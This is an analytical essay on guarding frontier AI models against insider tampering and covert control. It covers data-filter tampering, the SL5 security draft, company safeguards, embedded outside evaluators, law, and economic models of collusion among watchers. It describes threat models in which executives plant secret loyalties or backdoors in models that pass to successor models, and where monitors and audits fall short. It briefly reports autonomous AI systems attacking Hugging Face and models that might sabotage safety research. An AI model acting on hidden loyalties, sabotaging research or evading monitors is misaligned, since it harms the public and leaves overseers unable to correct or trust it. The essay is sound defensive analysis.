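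The company should also record which model wrote any model-generated text, because of an effect called subliminal learning. When a model with some trait generates data unrelated to that trait, a second model trained on the data picks up the trait anyway. This happens only if both models come from the same base model. A reviewer could read every line of such data and find nothing wrong, but a record of its source would at least show a reason to worry.

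Write-once logs also affect the count, because they stop an administrator like E from deleting the records that watchers rely on, provided she can't replace the system that writes them. But the log preserves false entries as well as true ones, and somebody still has to read it. A further step is to publish the log so that outsiders can read it too.

The filters that remove poisoned data also need protection, because someone who quietly weakens a filter doesn't have to touch the data. Banerjee and Aarne suggest requiring several approvals for each filter update and planting samples known to be malicious. If a filter lets the planted samples through, someone may have tampered with it.

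They also suggest splitting the work between teams so that no single insider understands the whole system. For example, one team could look for spam while another looks for hidden messages. They acknowledge that separate teams work more slowly and may build worse filters, and that the few people who do know the whole system become more powerful.

An even bigger drawback may be that people who can't see what another team is doing can't report it. Separating teams makes it harder for an outsider or a junior employee to learn how to get data past the filters. But if the person behind a scheme is one of the few who can see everything, the separation removes some of the people most likely to notice. Companies should probably keep the details of the filters secret while letting people in other teams see who changed them and when.

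### A design for the strongest attackers

Thiergart and colleagues combine many of these mechanisms in a draft standard for Security Level 5 (SL5), a term from a 2024 RAND Corporation report. The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group, released the draft in March 2026. The draft assumes an adversary comparable to 1,000 people who have expertise years ahead of the public state of the art, work on the operation for years, and can draw on up to $1 billion and a state's infrastructure. The task force's target is for companies to be able to reach this level by 2028 or 2029, and to put it into effect within six months of deciding to.

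Under the draft, a company would keep its most sensitive models on a network with no outside connections. The weights would sit within that network in "Weight Enclaves", each housed in a single building and running only code the company has tested and signed. Every employee would have a sensitivity level from one to five. Only people at level five, called custodians, could enter the secure areas without an escort, and at least two authorised people would have to be present at all times. Any operation on the weights would require dual authorisation involving at least one custodian. The draft suggests enforcing this with split keys or approval software, and leaves each company to define which commands require dual authorisation.

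The collusion threshold for those operations is therefore two, and an adversary with $1 billion could spend $500 million on each person. Thiergart and colleagues would also put custodians through interviews, intensive monitoring and fresh screening every 13 months. In the draft, they concede that private companies have a limited ability to vet people and may need the government's help.

To guard against common-cause failure, the draft also requires traffic between buildings to pass through two encryption devices in series from different suppliers, so a flaw in one company's product shouldn't expose the traffic. The draft defines "different suppliers" as different companies. That is easy to verify but, as in nuclear plants, doesn't guarantee different designs. The NIST text in the draft adds that variety makes a system more complicated, which can lead to mistakes.

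In an ordinary data centre, an administrator with full control of a host computer may be able to read or change what the attached AI chips are working on. The draft calls for chips that prevent this. The chip would control which memory the host can access, decrypt data only internally, and reject any code without a valid signature, even if the instruction to run it came from an administrator with full privileges.

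This would take a lot of power away from someone like E, but it would also add parties to the count. The manufacturer becomes a party because the chip accepts its firmware. So does whoever holds the key that signs the company's code, and if that is E, she has most of her power back. The signing key is therefore an excellent candidate for splitting. Companies also can't buy everything the draft includes. Thiergart and colleagues note that memory isolation on Nvidia's Blackwell chips depends on the host's processor, and that chipmakers need years to design such features.

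Under the draft, the company's own chief security officer or site security manager confirms that a site follows the rules. Thiergart and colleagues say it is an open question whether this self-certification gives any real assurance.

Research would be slower under these rules. Nobody could write and run code interactively inside an enclave. Large transfers between enclaves would have to travel on encrypted physical drives, which might rule out training one model across several sites. Banerjee and Aarne say that many of their own, milder proposals would impose "significant productivity taxes" and that this puts companies off. As a compromise, the draft keeps the enclaves strict but allows quicker work on the rest of the network, where AI models could run experiments in confined environments using code that humans haven't fully reviewed. This seems sensible, but it relies heavily on the review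 of code moving from the quick side to the strict side.

Much of the draft is about preventing theft. For instance, its controls would limit how fast data can leave an enclave, so that copying the weights would take impractically long. The controls that matter most against tampering are the signed code, the dual authorization and the screening of incoming data. The draft acknowledges that the best available screening isn't good enough against sophisticated attackers.

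### What the companies say they have in place

Anthropic has published more detail than most companies. Besides two-party control, its May 2025 report says that it requires cryptographically signed changes and extra reviews for some of the code in its most sensitive repositories, and that particular teams own the critical parts. Anthropic also uses its own model, Claude, to help review routine changes, which raises the separate problem of whether AI reviewers fail in the same way as AI authors. The report presents all these measures as already in operation, but says the company was still working to reduce "exceptions and bypasses" to its controls. Outsiders can't tell how often these occurred.

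These controls matter less than a definition at the back of the report, which limits the ASL-3 standard to "basic" insiders, who have no access to the systems that process model weights. The standard excludes "sophisticated" insiders, including anyone who has lasting access to those systems or can request temporary access. The people who use two-party control are in this excluded group. Two-party control probably makes things harder for them, but Anthropic doesn't claim that its security as a whole would stop them. In February 2026, the company still wrote that defending against sophisticated insiders would take more investment in security than it had achieved, according to *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*. Another Anthropic report from that month, on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, focuses on harm that results largely from the model's own actions and excludes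 harm that people intend.

In 2026, a few contractors at data-labelling firms exploited a flaw to get a key to Anthropic's models and used them for things outside their assigned work, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. The route stayed open for several weeks, and for about two of them it gave access to Mythos Preview, one of the company's most capable models. Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning about it from an outside tip. The contractors didn't take any weights or change the models, so this wasn't covert control. It does suggest that a company can have two-party control over the weights and much weaker control over who uses the model.

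At the end of August 2026, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* said that the company was still building controls to stop employees from running AI agents with weaker safeguards. The controls were meant to prevent employees from doing this by accident.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, from May 2026, gives less detail. It says that the company protects unreleased weights with encryption, continuous monitoring, and access controls such as multi-party approval and detailed logging. It also says that OpenAI screens its staff and watches for unusual activity. It doesn't say how many people must approve a request, which requests need approval, or whether anyone can bypass the process. The framework therefore doesn't establish a collusion threshold, though the threshold is presumably at least two people for whatever the approvals cover.

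Hashes are least useful during training, and for that stage OpenAI has so far described mainly an aim. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, argues that companies should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results. Ideally, these documents would be safety cases, meaning full arguments backed by evidence. Requiring them could give a second party regular opportunities to object while the weights are still changing. But OpenAI calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and was still working on the framework.

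*Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* notes that Google DeepMind's September 2025 Frontier Safety Framework describes "illustrative" mitigations for high-stakes internal uses where a model might undermine human control. Because these are only illustrations, they may not reflect what the company does, and they concern the model more than the staff. But Google, DeepMind's parent company, has for years built a control on staff into its technical systems. Binary Authorization for Borg checks that software has gone through the required review before it runs on the company's servers. Extending a similar check to model weights would be a natural step, but a rule about code doesn't automatically cover them.

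None of these technical controls determines who decides to release a model. Under the 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, an internal group of leaders called the Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, senior leadership can approve or reject its recommendations, and a committee of the board oversees those decisions. A server that requires two valid signatures will accept them even if both signers are following the same executive's instructions.

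## The view that outsiders must hold part of the authority

If both signers answer to one executive, the second signature may add very little. In Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that the most significant security threat comes from insiders, especially senior executives, who may already have the permissions needed to insert a secret loyalty into an AI system, or may be able to demand them. They also name heads of state and military officials as people who might misuse advanced AI to take power. They therefore want people outside the company, and outside any single branch of government, to have some of the knowledge and some of the power to say no.

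Even a dictator depends on soldiers, officials and workers, who can refuse to cooperate. Forethought expects AI far more capable than that of 2025 to remove this dependence. In its main example, a chief executive replaces employees with obedient AI systems and tells them to make the next generation secretly loyal to him. Each generation then does this to the next, until the military buys one of these systems. Only the chief executive has to know about the plan, so no colleague could leak it.

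Forethought doesn't turn this into a count, but its argument can easily be extended to one. An executive who can instruct, reassign and replace every checker is in the same position as E, the administrator who could give herself any permission, so all the checks that report to that executive count as one. This slightly understates the protection checkers provide, because they can refuse an order, resign or call a journalist, and an executive who has to replace three people in a month will attract attention. Replacing checkers unnoticed is easier when they are AI systems, since companies already replace those every few months.

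### What Forethought proposes

Forethought wants different human teams within the company to control different stages of development, even after AI could do all the work. This would keep at least a minimum number of people involved. But the teams would still have the same boss, which is why most of the other proposals bring in outsiders.

The first is an external audit for secret loyalties. Testing the finished model isn't enough, because someone may have trained it to pass. Forethought wants auditors to see the model's internals and training data and, ideally, the training code, the code that generated the data, the history of changes to that code, and relevant logs. It reasons that inserting a loyalty may require quite specific techniques, which are much easier to spot in the code and data than in the model's answers. If a company refuses outsiders this much access, Forethought suggests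 that an internal team audit with full access and an external team with less. But a dishonest executive would control the internal team, which has the most access.

Governments would buy military AI from several suppliers and make sure no one person directs enough of it to stage a coup. If one supplier's systems had a secret loyalty, the others might not share it, and systems from companies of similar ability could monitor each other. This works only while several companies are near the frontier. Forethought therefore advises against merging AI development into a single national project unless that is necessary to reduce other risks.

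Companies would also share information about what their models can do, who uses them and for what, and which rules they follow. Where publishing this information would be dangerous, companies would still give it to a significant number of employees, to officials, to expert bodies, and to legislators, including several from every major party. Most legislators can't judge whether a technical briefing is accurate, so Forethought wants auditors with enough access to verify it and to check that any redactions are appropriate.

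Besides outsiders who only watch, Forethought wants some whose approval is required. Contracts could let a government or a company veto a particularly dangerous project, and regulation could require a company to get permission before some kinds of development or deployment. Forethought concedes that a powerful leader could remove many of the safeguards it proposes. But an executive acting alone can't cancel government oversight, and would have to justify removing the other safeguards to people who had come to rely on them.

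### The outsiders now inside Anthropic and OpenAI

Until recently, outside evaluators usually got a finished model shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests at that stage could not have caught problems like the Hugging Face incident, in which OpenAI's autonomous systems attacked a site where developers share AI models. That problem arose much earlier in development. Apollo, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, adds that companies use models internally long before release, and that much of the risk depends on the procedures around a model.

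The exercise behind METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* was a step toward giving outsiders part of the authority. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR, a non-profit evaluator, access to their most capable internal models, including the raw text in which the models reason before answering. But the companies approved what METR disclosed and could withdraw partway through.

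In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's, Sam Altman, promised outside evaluators "employee-like" access. Evaluators with continuing access inside a company are called embedded assessors. Anthropic made the promise first, and its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) presents the arrangement as a way to be accountable for decisions that depend on information it can't publish. The Japanese editor 春夏冬 details the terms in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* (2026). Anthropic has three tiers of evaluator. The lowest gets only what Anthropic chooses for a narrow study and needs Anthropic's approval to publish. The middle tier sees more and can publish without approval. METR, the only evaluator in the top tier, has the same publication rights as the middle tier, and Anthropic encourages employees to talk to it as they would to a colleague working on alignment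 risk.

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* followed on 16 November and named four organisations: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* give further details, as do the long quotations in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026). Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that OpenAI had already said it wanted time to fix any problems assessors found before they published their findings.

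| Assessor | Access | Scope | Right to publish | Redaction | Delay | Can block a release |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| METR at Anthropic | Six people with about the same access as Anthropic's own risk team, except customer data, legally privileged material and model architecture | Risk levels, incidents and how safeguards work in practice | Yes, without a veto | Preset categories, which Anthropic interprets | None announced | No |
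| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six people for four months; selected models, checkpoints, training data, monitoring records and approved staff | Whether models try to subvert control, and whether OpenAI would detect it | Yes, two reports | Confidential information, though not simply because a finding is unfavourable | OpenAI may request one | No |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | Model internals | Monitoring and debugging of training runs | Yes, as the work progresses | Confidential information | OpenAI may request one | No |
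| METR at OpenAI | Checkpoints, transcripts and monitoring records from one training run | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run; a test of its monitors should follow | Yes | Confidential information | OpenAI may request one | No |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks; a handful of models, selected internal tests, transcripts and safety documents | How well OpenAI's tests catch deception, manipulation and similar behaviour | Yes, except results on internal-only models | Intellectual property and other non-public information | OpenAI may request one | No |

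None of the announced terms lets an assessor stop a release, so all five assessors are watchers rather than approvers. Transluce comes closest to reaching an approver, because its unredacted findings will go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. OpenAI has said since 2024 that this committee can delay a release over safety concerns.

Some outside overseers guard against covert control better than others. Goodfire reports mainly to OpenAI's own researchers, and Mowshowitz thinks its role looks a lot like contract work. Such reports help with debugging, but they offer little protection if one of those insiders is seeking covert control.

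Access to employees is another weak point. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that in Apollo's pilot, if an employee whom OpenAI hasn't pre-approved contacts the assessors, they must bring OpenAI in before any substantive conversation. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, complained that no assessor can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees and that it expects to deepen these relationships. The pre-approval rule is probably only a nuisance for most safety questions, but an engineer who suspects a senior executive would have to let the company know before talking to Apollo, and many would decide not to talk.

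Apollo also can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally attests to the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo can say so.

### What the arrangements have produced so far

METR has already contradicted Anthropic in public. Anthropic concluded in an August 2026 risk report that its models posed a low risk of catastrophe from automated research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that the risk was low but finds it plausible that the models had crossed the company's early warning threshold. An internal reviewer could have reached the same conclusion, but the public might never have heard about it.

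An earlier METR review, from 20 October, shows what access can add. It covered a different part of the same report, on misaligned models in high-stakes settings. METR saw a private version with real examples of worrying behaviour and of how Anthropic's monitors had responded. According to 春夏冬, this led METR to think that two routes to sabotaging safety research were riskier, and the monitors weaker, than the public version suggested. METR recommended that Anthropic publish four of the items it had removed. METR had agreed to the review under older terms that let Anthropic veto it, but Anthropic made no redactions.

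The limits of publishing became clearer two weeks later. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, which is broader than the preset categories Anthropic had announced in October. METR could freely state its overall conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other AI developers move faster. METR was allowed to disclose the removal, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

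Anthropic's reason seems plausible, and METR doesn't accuse it of hiding bad news. Still, readers have to take METR's word for much of the argument. That is better than taking Anthropic's word, because two organisations would now have to mislead them. But a redaction can turn a detailed warning into a vague one, which a regulator or journalist will find harder to act on.

### What the law requires

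These arrangements are voluntary. The European Union comes closest to requiring outside evaluation. Companies that sign the safety chapter of its code of practice for general-purpose AI commit to having qualified independent evaluators test models that pose systemic risks, alongside their own tests. A company can skip the outside evaluation if its model is at least as safe as a similar one that has already been through the process, or if it searched early and couldn't find a suitable evaluator. Signing is optional, but it is a recognised way to show compliance with the AI Act, which is binding.

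The Act also gives the European Commission powers that no embedded assessor has. The Commission can evaluate a model itself, appoint independent experts to do so, and ask for access to source code. Since August 2026, it has been able to enforce the rules with fines, and it can require a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. The Commission is therefore an outsider that can stop a model, although companies don't need its approval before each release.

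California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, relies on disclosure. Large frontier developers must publish a safety framework that covers how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks. When they release a new frontier model, they must also report the extent of third-party evaluators' involvement. A company that used none can comply by saying so. An earlier draft would have required annual independent audits from 2030, but legislators dropped that clause. The law also protects employees who report catastrophic risks, which strengthens oversight from inside the company.

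New York's RAISE Act will take effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 on the understanding that legislators would amend it, and the amended version closely follows California's SB 53. It adds an office in the state's Department of Financial Services and requires companies to report safety incidents within 72 hours. Like SB 53, it requires companies to be open about outside evaluation but does not require an audit.

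A legal duty to undergo an audit would also have to specify how thorough the audit must be. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), by former OpenAI policy researcher Miles Brundage and others, proposes a scale of four AI Assurance Levels. The lowest involves time-limited audits of particular systems, while the highest involves continuous verification that should work even if the company tries to deceive the auditor. The paper recommends the first level as a baseline for frontier developers and the second as a near-term goal for the most advanced ones.

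If an executive has a secret scheme, the company, or at least the part of it that matters, is trying to deceive its auditor. The lower levels therefore offer limited protection against the threat Forethought has in mind, though they would help catch honest mistakes. A six-week pilot in which the company chooses the documents is probably near the bottom of the scale. METR's arrangement at Anthropic looks stronger, but a lot depends on whether METR's staff can find records that nobody has offered them.

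### One company with and without an outsider

The small company from earlier had four people with permissions, two watchers, F and G, and a collusion threshold of four. Adding H, a chief executive who can give herself any permission and decide what happens to F's and G's reports, lowers the threshold to one. The table below shows what happens when the company brings in an outside party, M, and then a second one, N, assuming H can't change what either of them sees, says or signs.

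| Outside party | Who must be compromised | Threshold |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | H | 1 |
| A watcher who would notice any tampering and can publish | H and M | 2 |
| A watcher whose agreed scope leaves out some kinds of tampering | H | 1 |
| An approver whose signature the release software requires | H and M | 2 |
| A watcher who would notice any tampering, plus an approver from another organisation | H, M and N | 3 |

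The third row may be the most realistic. One gap in the watcher's scope is enough to return the threshold to one. METR's first assessment at OpenAI covers a single training run. Apollo is investigating whether models covertly work against their developers' intentions, but a model secretly loyal to its developer's chief executive might be doing what that developer intended. OpenAI's pilots may therefore not raise the threshold for covert control by executives. METR's broader role at Anthropic could raise it to two, if METR's staff examine who changed what as well as how the models behave.

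METR's six people at Anthropic share an employer, a set of tools and whatever records Anthropic lets them see. One missing record could mislead all of them, so it's safer to count them as one party. Counting them as six watchers would give a threshold of seven.

A watcher and an approver each raise the threshold to two, but the approver has the easier job. A watcher has to find something wrong, whereas an approver can withhold a signature until the company shows that nothing is wrong. The advantage disappears if the approver signs after seeing only a set of test results, because H then needs only to deceive M, not recruit her.

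The count also depends on whether H can get rid of M. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) answers "No", partly because Anthropic could revoke any authority METR has. That is correct about the authority, but an executive couldn't revoke it covertly, because METR could say publicly that it had lost access. Whether this protects anyone depends on what regulators, customers and employees would do next, and nothing currently obliges them to act. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), Anthropic aims to publish a proposal by 15 December 2026 on how governments could support embedded evaluators, including their funding, access and independence. A law requiring companies to keep an assessor would address Gyges's objection about revocation more directly than any contract, but would leave open who appoints and pays the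 assessor.

### Secrets, governments and hidden loyalties

Involving outsiders gives more people access to secrets, and evaluators can be easier to attack than the companies they evaluate. METR (2026) reported two security incidents from that spring. In March, attackers stole a key to publicly available models and used a substantial amount of credit. In May, attackers systematically probed METR's systems and tried but failed to reach internal data through an entry point METR had exposed by mistake. METR believes nobody accessed sensitive information, but it treated both incidents as near misses and spent more on security afterwards.

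Anthropic's terms reduce much of this risk. The six people use company hardware and work under an enforceable contract. Anthropic keeps them separate from the rest of METR, and withholds its models' architecture because METR also works with competitors. Anthropic says the architecture is rarely relevant to risk and that it can approve exceptions. Six closely supervised people are a small addition to a workforce that already handles the same secrets. The risk would grow if dozens of organisations had the same access, so it is probably better to give a few assessors deep access than to give many assessors limited access.

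Forethought distinguishes between sharing information and sharing dangerous capabilities. It doesn't want military capabilities to spread widely, but it considers it very risky for only one actor to have them. It proposes that several government bodies oversee how these capabilities are developed and used.

The more serious objection is that a government may want control for itself. Forethought's examples include a popular president who deploys AI across the executive branch and demands that it put presidential directives first. If the outside approver works for that president, the company has shared authority with the person it should worry about. Forethought would therefore spread oversight across the executive, legislative committees and courts, and ideally allied countries too. Including several members of every major party gives the opposition the same briefing as the government.

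Including opposition members in oversight helps less where one party dominates the legislature or where secrecy laws stop those members from speaking. The kind of power the government gets may matter more. A party that can only block a release can't use that power to insert a loyalty into the model, because it has no access to the weights or the training data. Adding a required approver never lowers the number of parties that must be compromised, whereas letting an official change the model can lower it to one. A government with a veto could still refuse to approve a model until the company agrees to a favour, but it would then need the company's cooperation, and people on both sides could expose the deal.

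The last objection is that auditors may not know what to look for. Even competent, honest auditors cannot yet rule out a hidden loyalty. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, points out that there are also no settled methods for measuring a related risk, that AI systems might try to undermine human control, and that companies rarely make standardised claims that an outsider could verify. In its October review of Anthropic's report, METR agreed that the risk was low but didn't think the report's methods would reliably have detected a high one.

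An approver who can't tell a clean model from a tampered one might still sign, and the signature could make everyone else less careful. The best reply is that the assessor can also examine evidence outside the model. People leave traces when they change training data, run unusual jobs or grant themselves permissions, and an accountant could follow some of those traces without understanding neural networks. OpenAI says its assessors can see source code and training data when an evaluation needs them. None of the announced pilots includes an assessment of who changed that code and data, and on whose instructions.

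## The view that division works only where interests are opposed

An assessor who traces a suspicious change to an executive must still want to report it. Political economists argue that putting people in separate offices achieves nothing by itself, because those people will cover for each other whenever both gain from it. Political economists therefore ask how many parties a scheme needs and what it would take to keep each one silent. If a second approver owns shares that would collapse in a scandal, the scheme may need two people, but the second may stay silent without being bribed.

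### Madison's argument and the problem of parties

James Madison made the classic case for this view in *Federalist 51* (1788), an essay supporting the proposed US Constitution. He thought the legislature, the executive and the courts would stay separate only if the people in each had the legal means and the "personal motives" to resist the others. "Ambition must be made to counteract ambition," he wrote. A senator would defend the Senate's powers because his own importance depended on them. Madison also wanted each branch to depend as little as possible on the others for its pay, because its independence would otherwise be "merely nominal".

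An AI company's safety team might have the right to block a release but lack the motive to use it if the chief executive sets its members' bonuses.

In 2006, the law professors Daryl Levinson and Richard Pildes argued in "Separation of Parties, Not Powers" that Madison had relied on the wrong motive, because politicians' careers depend more on their party than on their branch. A senator gains little by embarrassing a president of the same party, so Congress checks the president mainly when another party controls it. One remedy they discussed is to give the minority party its own oversight powers. Britain has a version of this, since by convention an opposition member chairs the House of Commons committee that examines public spending.

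New America's *There is no separation of powers without divided government* lists some evidence for this view. Democrats controlled Congress under a Republican president during Watergate, the Church Committee's 1975 inquiry into spying by the CIA and FBI, and the Iran-Contra hearings. Republicans controlled Congress when the House impeached Andrew Johnson and Bill Clinton. The House has since impeached Donald Trump twice, both times with a Democratic majority. But these are all successes, so they don't show how many abuses divided governments failed to stop.

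In *Intraparty Conflict and the Separation of Powers*, Elinson (2023) thinks that scholars have paid too much attention to conflict between parties. He examines the Clinton and Trump impeachments and major efforts to reform immigration, healthcare and social security law. He argues that conflict between a Congress of one party and a president of the other has not yet produced a sustained defence of Congress's powers, and has done "quite the opposite". One possible reason is that a party can want to defeat a president without wanting to weaken the presidency, which it hopes to win next time. Elinson puts more weight on disagreements within parties.

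If he is right, an AI company's rivals may be a worse check on it than insiders who disagree with its leaders. A rival wants the company's customers and may not care how well anyone oversees either firm, while a respected researcher who distrusts the chief executive's plans may care a great deal.

### How to price a watcher's silence

Economists have expressed Madison's point about motives mathematically. The standard model, which Jean Tirole published in 1986, has an owner, a supervisor and an agent. The agent does the work and knows things the owner doesn't. The supervisor is a watcher in the sense used so far.

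The model runs in four steps:

1. The supervisor looks at the agent's work and either finds evidence or finds nothing.
2. If there is evidence the agent would like to hide, the agent can offer a payment for silence.
3. The supervisor either hands over the evidence or claims to have found nothing.
4. The owner pays both of them according to the report.

The supervisor can hide evidence but can't forge it. The owner knows the agent could bribe the supervisor and can prevent this by making a true report worth more to the supervisor than anything the agent would pay.

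For example, suppose the supervisor's silence is worth 100 to the agent, and a bribe loses a fifth of its value because the two have to disguise it, perhaps as a consulting fee or a job for a relative. The agent will pay at most 100, of which 80 reaches the supervisor, so the owner has to offer the supervisor more than 80 for a report.

Suppose there are two supervisors, either of whom could expose the scheme alone, and the owner rewards each for reporting. The agent has to silence both with the same 100. However the agent divides it, at least one supervisor will receive no more than 50, so a reward of more than 50 each is enough to break the deal.

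This is only an illustration. It assumes that everyone knows these amounts and cares only about money, that reporting costs the supervisors nothing, that the owner always pays the rewards, and that the supervisors don't bargain as a team. It also assumes that each supervisor has enough evidence to expose the scheme alone. The table below shows what happens if exposure takes more than one report and each person is rewarded only if it succeeds.

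| Supervisors | Reports needed to expose the scheme | People the agent must silence | Reward each supervisor must be able to earn |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | More than 80 |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | More than 40 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | More than 80 |
| 3 | 1 | 3 | More than 26.7 |
| 3 | 2 | 2 | More than 40 |

When two supervisors each hold half the evidence, the agent needs to bribe only one of them, while the owner has to offer each of them the full 80. Splitting sensitive work so that no team in a company sees all of it may stop any one team from tampering, but it can also make it cheaper to bribe someone to stay silent.

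Adding a second supervisor doesn't necessarily save the owner money either. If both report, the owner pays a little over 80 in total, just as with one supervisor. The owner could cut this to just over 40 by paying only the first to report. But two supervisors who trust each other would then do better by sharing 80 from the agent than 40 from the owner, so the cheaper scheme works only if they can't make a deal with each other.

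Reporting usually has a personal cost too. If each supervisor would lose 60 in earnings, the reward has to exceed 140 for a single supervisor, or 100 each for two. The total for two is now 200, because the owner has to compensate both for their lost earnings. Protecting people who report is therefore worth more as the number of supervisors grows.

### What the theory adds about dividing supervision

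Laffont and Martimort's *Separation of Regulators Against Collusive Behavior* (1999) studies regulators who would all take a bribe if it paid them to. It shows that splitting the tasks and means of monitoring among several such regulators can still protect the public. The mechanism differs from the one in the example above. Here the regulators propose the corrupt deals, and each has only part of the information. Competition between them then makes bribery easier to prevent, provided each makes an offer the firm would accept whatever its circumstances.

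Partial knowledge may help because it lowers the payment a regulator can safely demand for his silence. If he knows that silence is worth 100 to a firm, he can demand 100 and keep 80. If he knows only that it is worth either 40 or 100, and wants to be sure the firm accepts, he can demand only 40 and keep 32. A reward of more than 32 would then be enough to make him report.

This is consistent with the warning about dividing evidence. Each watcher should have enough evidence to expose wrongdoing without the others' help, but doesn't need to know how much the wrongdoing is worth or what the other watchers have found.

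Separation also has drawbacks, because regulators who can't coordinate may duplicate work or give a firm contradictory orders. Hemsley (2016), in *Corruption and optimal regulation under common agency*, finds that separating self-interested regulators is best when the projects they regulate are large. Separation helps by stopping them from jointly taking everything the firm earns from its private information. For AI, this suggests using separate watchers for a frontier model, but perhaps not for every minor product update.

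Another option is to divide supervision by time. In *The Public Management of Risk*, Hiriart, Martimort and Pouyet (2010) compare monitors who inspect a risky firm before an accident with monitors who investigate afterwards. They show that separating the two roles makes an investigation after an accident more likely and helps prevent capture, where a regulator comes to serve the firm. In AI, if the person who approved a model also investigates its failures, an honest investigation could expose that person's mistake or a bribe. After the Grok edit, xAI itself gave the public an account of how someone had got round its review.

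An owner can also make bribes harder to pay. In the original example, if half of a bribe were lost instead of a fifth, a reward of just over 50 would be enough for one supervisor. *The Politics of Government Decision Making* (Laffont and Tirole, 1988) compares two mandates a legislature might give a regulator who may side with the industry, and finds that the choice depends on how much value collusion wastes and how well outside watchdog groups supervise the regulator. Rules against gifts and later job offers increase the waste. The SL5 draft would restrict what custodians, its most trusted employees, may do after leaving. These restrictions could have the same effect, though Thiergart and colleagues propose them for security in general. They would need an exception for reporting wrongdoing, or they would discourage that as well.

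Finally, the owner can reduce the amount at stake. If silence is worth 50 to the agent instead of 100, one supervisor needs a reward of just over 40, the same as each of two supervisors needed in the original case. Limiting how much any one AI model controls would reduce the stakes, and it would help even if the supervisors were no more honest.

### Watchers who don't look, and evidence that proves little

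In Tirole's model, the bribe comes after the supervisor has found something. *Two Types of Collusion in a Model of Hierarchical Agency* (Bac and Kucuksenel, 2006) adds an earlier bribe, given in return for not looking at all. The supervisor can then say truthfully that he found nothing. The paper shows that the owner can ignore this kind of deal if looking takes little effort and is likely to produce information.

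Looking for a secret loyalty takes effort and may fail. Suppose an inspection takes effort that the watcher values at 30 and has a one in four chance of finding a loyalty that exists. A reward of 80 for finding one is then worth only 20 on average, so the watcher would rather not look, even without a bribe. If the model were certain to have a secret loyalty, the reward would have to exceed 120 to make looking worthwhile. If only one model in 20 has one, the reward would have to exceed 2,400.

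Paying watchers only for discoveries is therefore a poor way to fund this work. It would make more sense to pay them for inspecting and then test whether they did it. A company could slip in a few models it had deliberately tampered with, much as Banerjee and Aarne suggest planting malicious samples to test a data filter. A watcher who had stopped inspecting would miss the planted models. The person planting them would have to be independent of anyone with a reason to warn the watcher.

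The models also assume hard evidence, but an odd pattern in training data may prove nothing by itself. If watchers can exaggerate, large rewards may lead them to raise false alarms. A dishonest watcher could even demand money from an innocent researcher by threatening to accuse them.

Supervision can still be useful when evidence is weak. *Collusion, Delegation and Supervision with Soft Information* (Faure-Grimaud, Laffont and Martimort, 2003) shows that supervision has value even if nobody can verify the reports, when the supervisor and the agent each know something the other doesn't. This uncertainty makes a corrupt bargain harder to reach. A researcher who has tampered with a model may not know how much a watcher suspects, and offering a bribe would reveal that there was something to find.

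### When separating powers makes matters worse

Dividing authority can also give more people a chance to abuse it. In *Separation of powers and accountability*, Persson, Roland and Tabellini (1997) ask when separate branches help voters control politicians who would use their power for private gain. They find that each branch may reveal information the other would have kept from voters, and that voters can play the branches against each other by aligning the weaker branch's interests with their own.

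Both benefits require a suitable design, such as one that gives the branches conflicting interests but requires both to agree before anything happens. For instance, one branch might decide how much tax to raise and the other how to spend it. If the branch that sets the tax gets nothing from a bigger budget, it has little reason to help the other waste money.

If the branches don't need each other's agreement to act, separation can create what Persson and colleagues call a "common pool" problem, in which each branch takes from the same budget but bears only part of the damage. A simplified case, which is not their model, shows how this can be worse than having a single ruler.

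An official can either take the whole budget of 100 today and lose office, or take only what voters allow and keep an office worth 60 to him in future. Voters have to let him take at least 40, because otherwise he would do better by taking everything. If the job is split into two offices worth 30 each, and each official can draw on the budget without the other's consent, voters have to let each of them take at least 35, which raises the public's minimum loss from 40 to 70. An official who takes 35 and keeps his office has 65, the same as he would get by taking everything the other leaves.

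If every withdrawal needs both officials' consent, neither can take the money alone. But if they can agree on how to share it, they can act as one official, and voters again lose 40. Voters do better only if the two officials need each other's consent and have trouble making a deal, as the political economists argue.

Something similar could happen at an AI company where several executives can each add instructions to a model's system prompt. One might want the model to favour a product and another might want it to favour a political ally. Each gets the full benefit of his own addition, while the whole company bears the loss of public trust. Requiring every executive to approve every change would help, unless they traded favours. The company would then need at least one approver who gained nothing from either addition.

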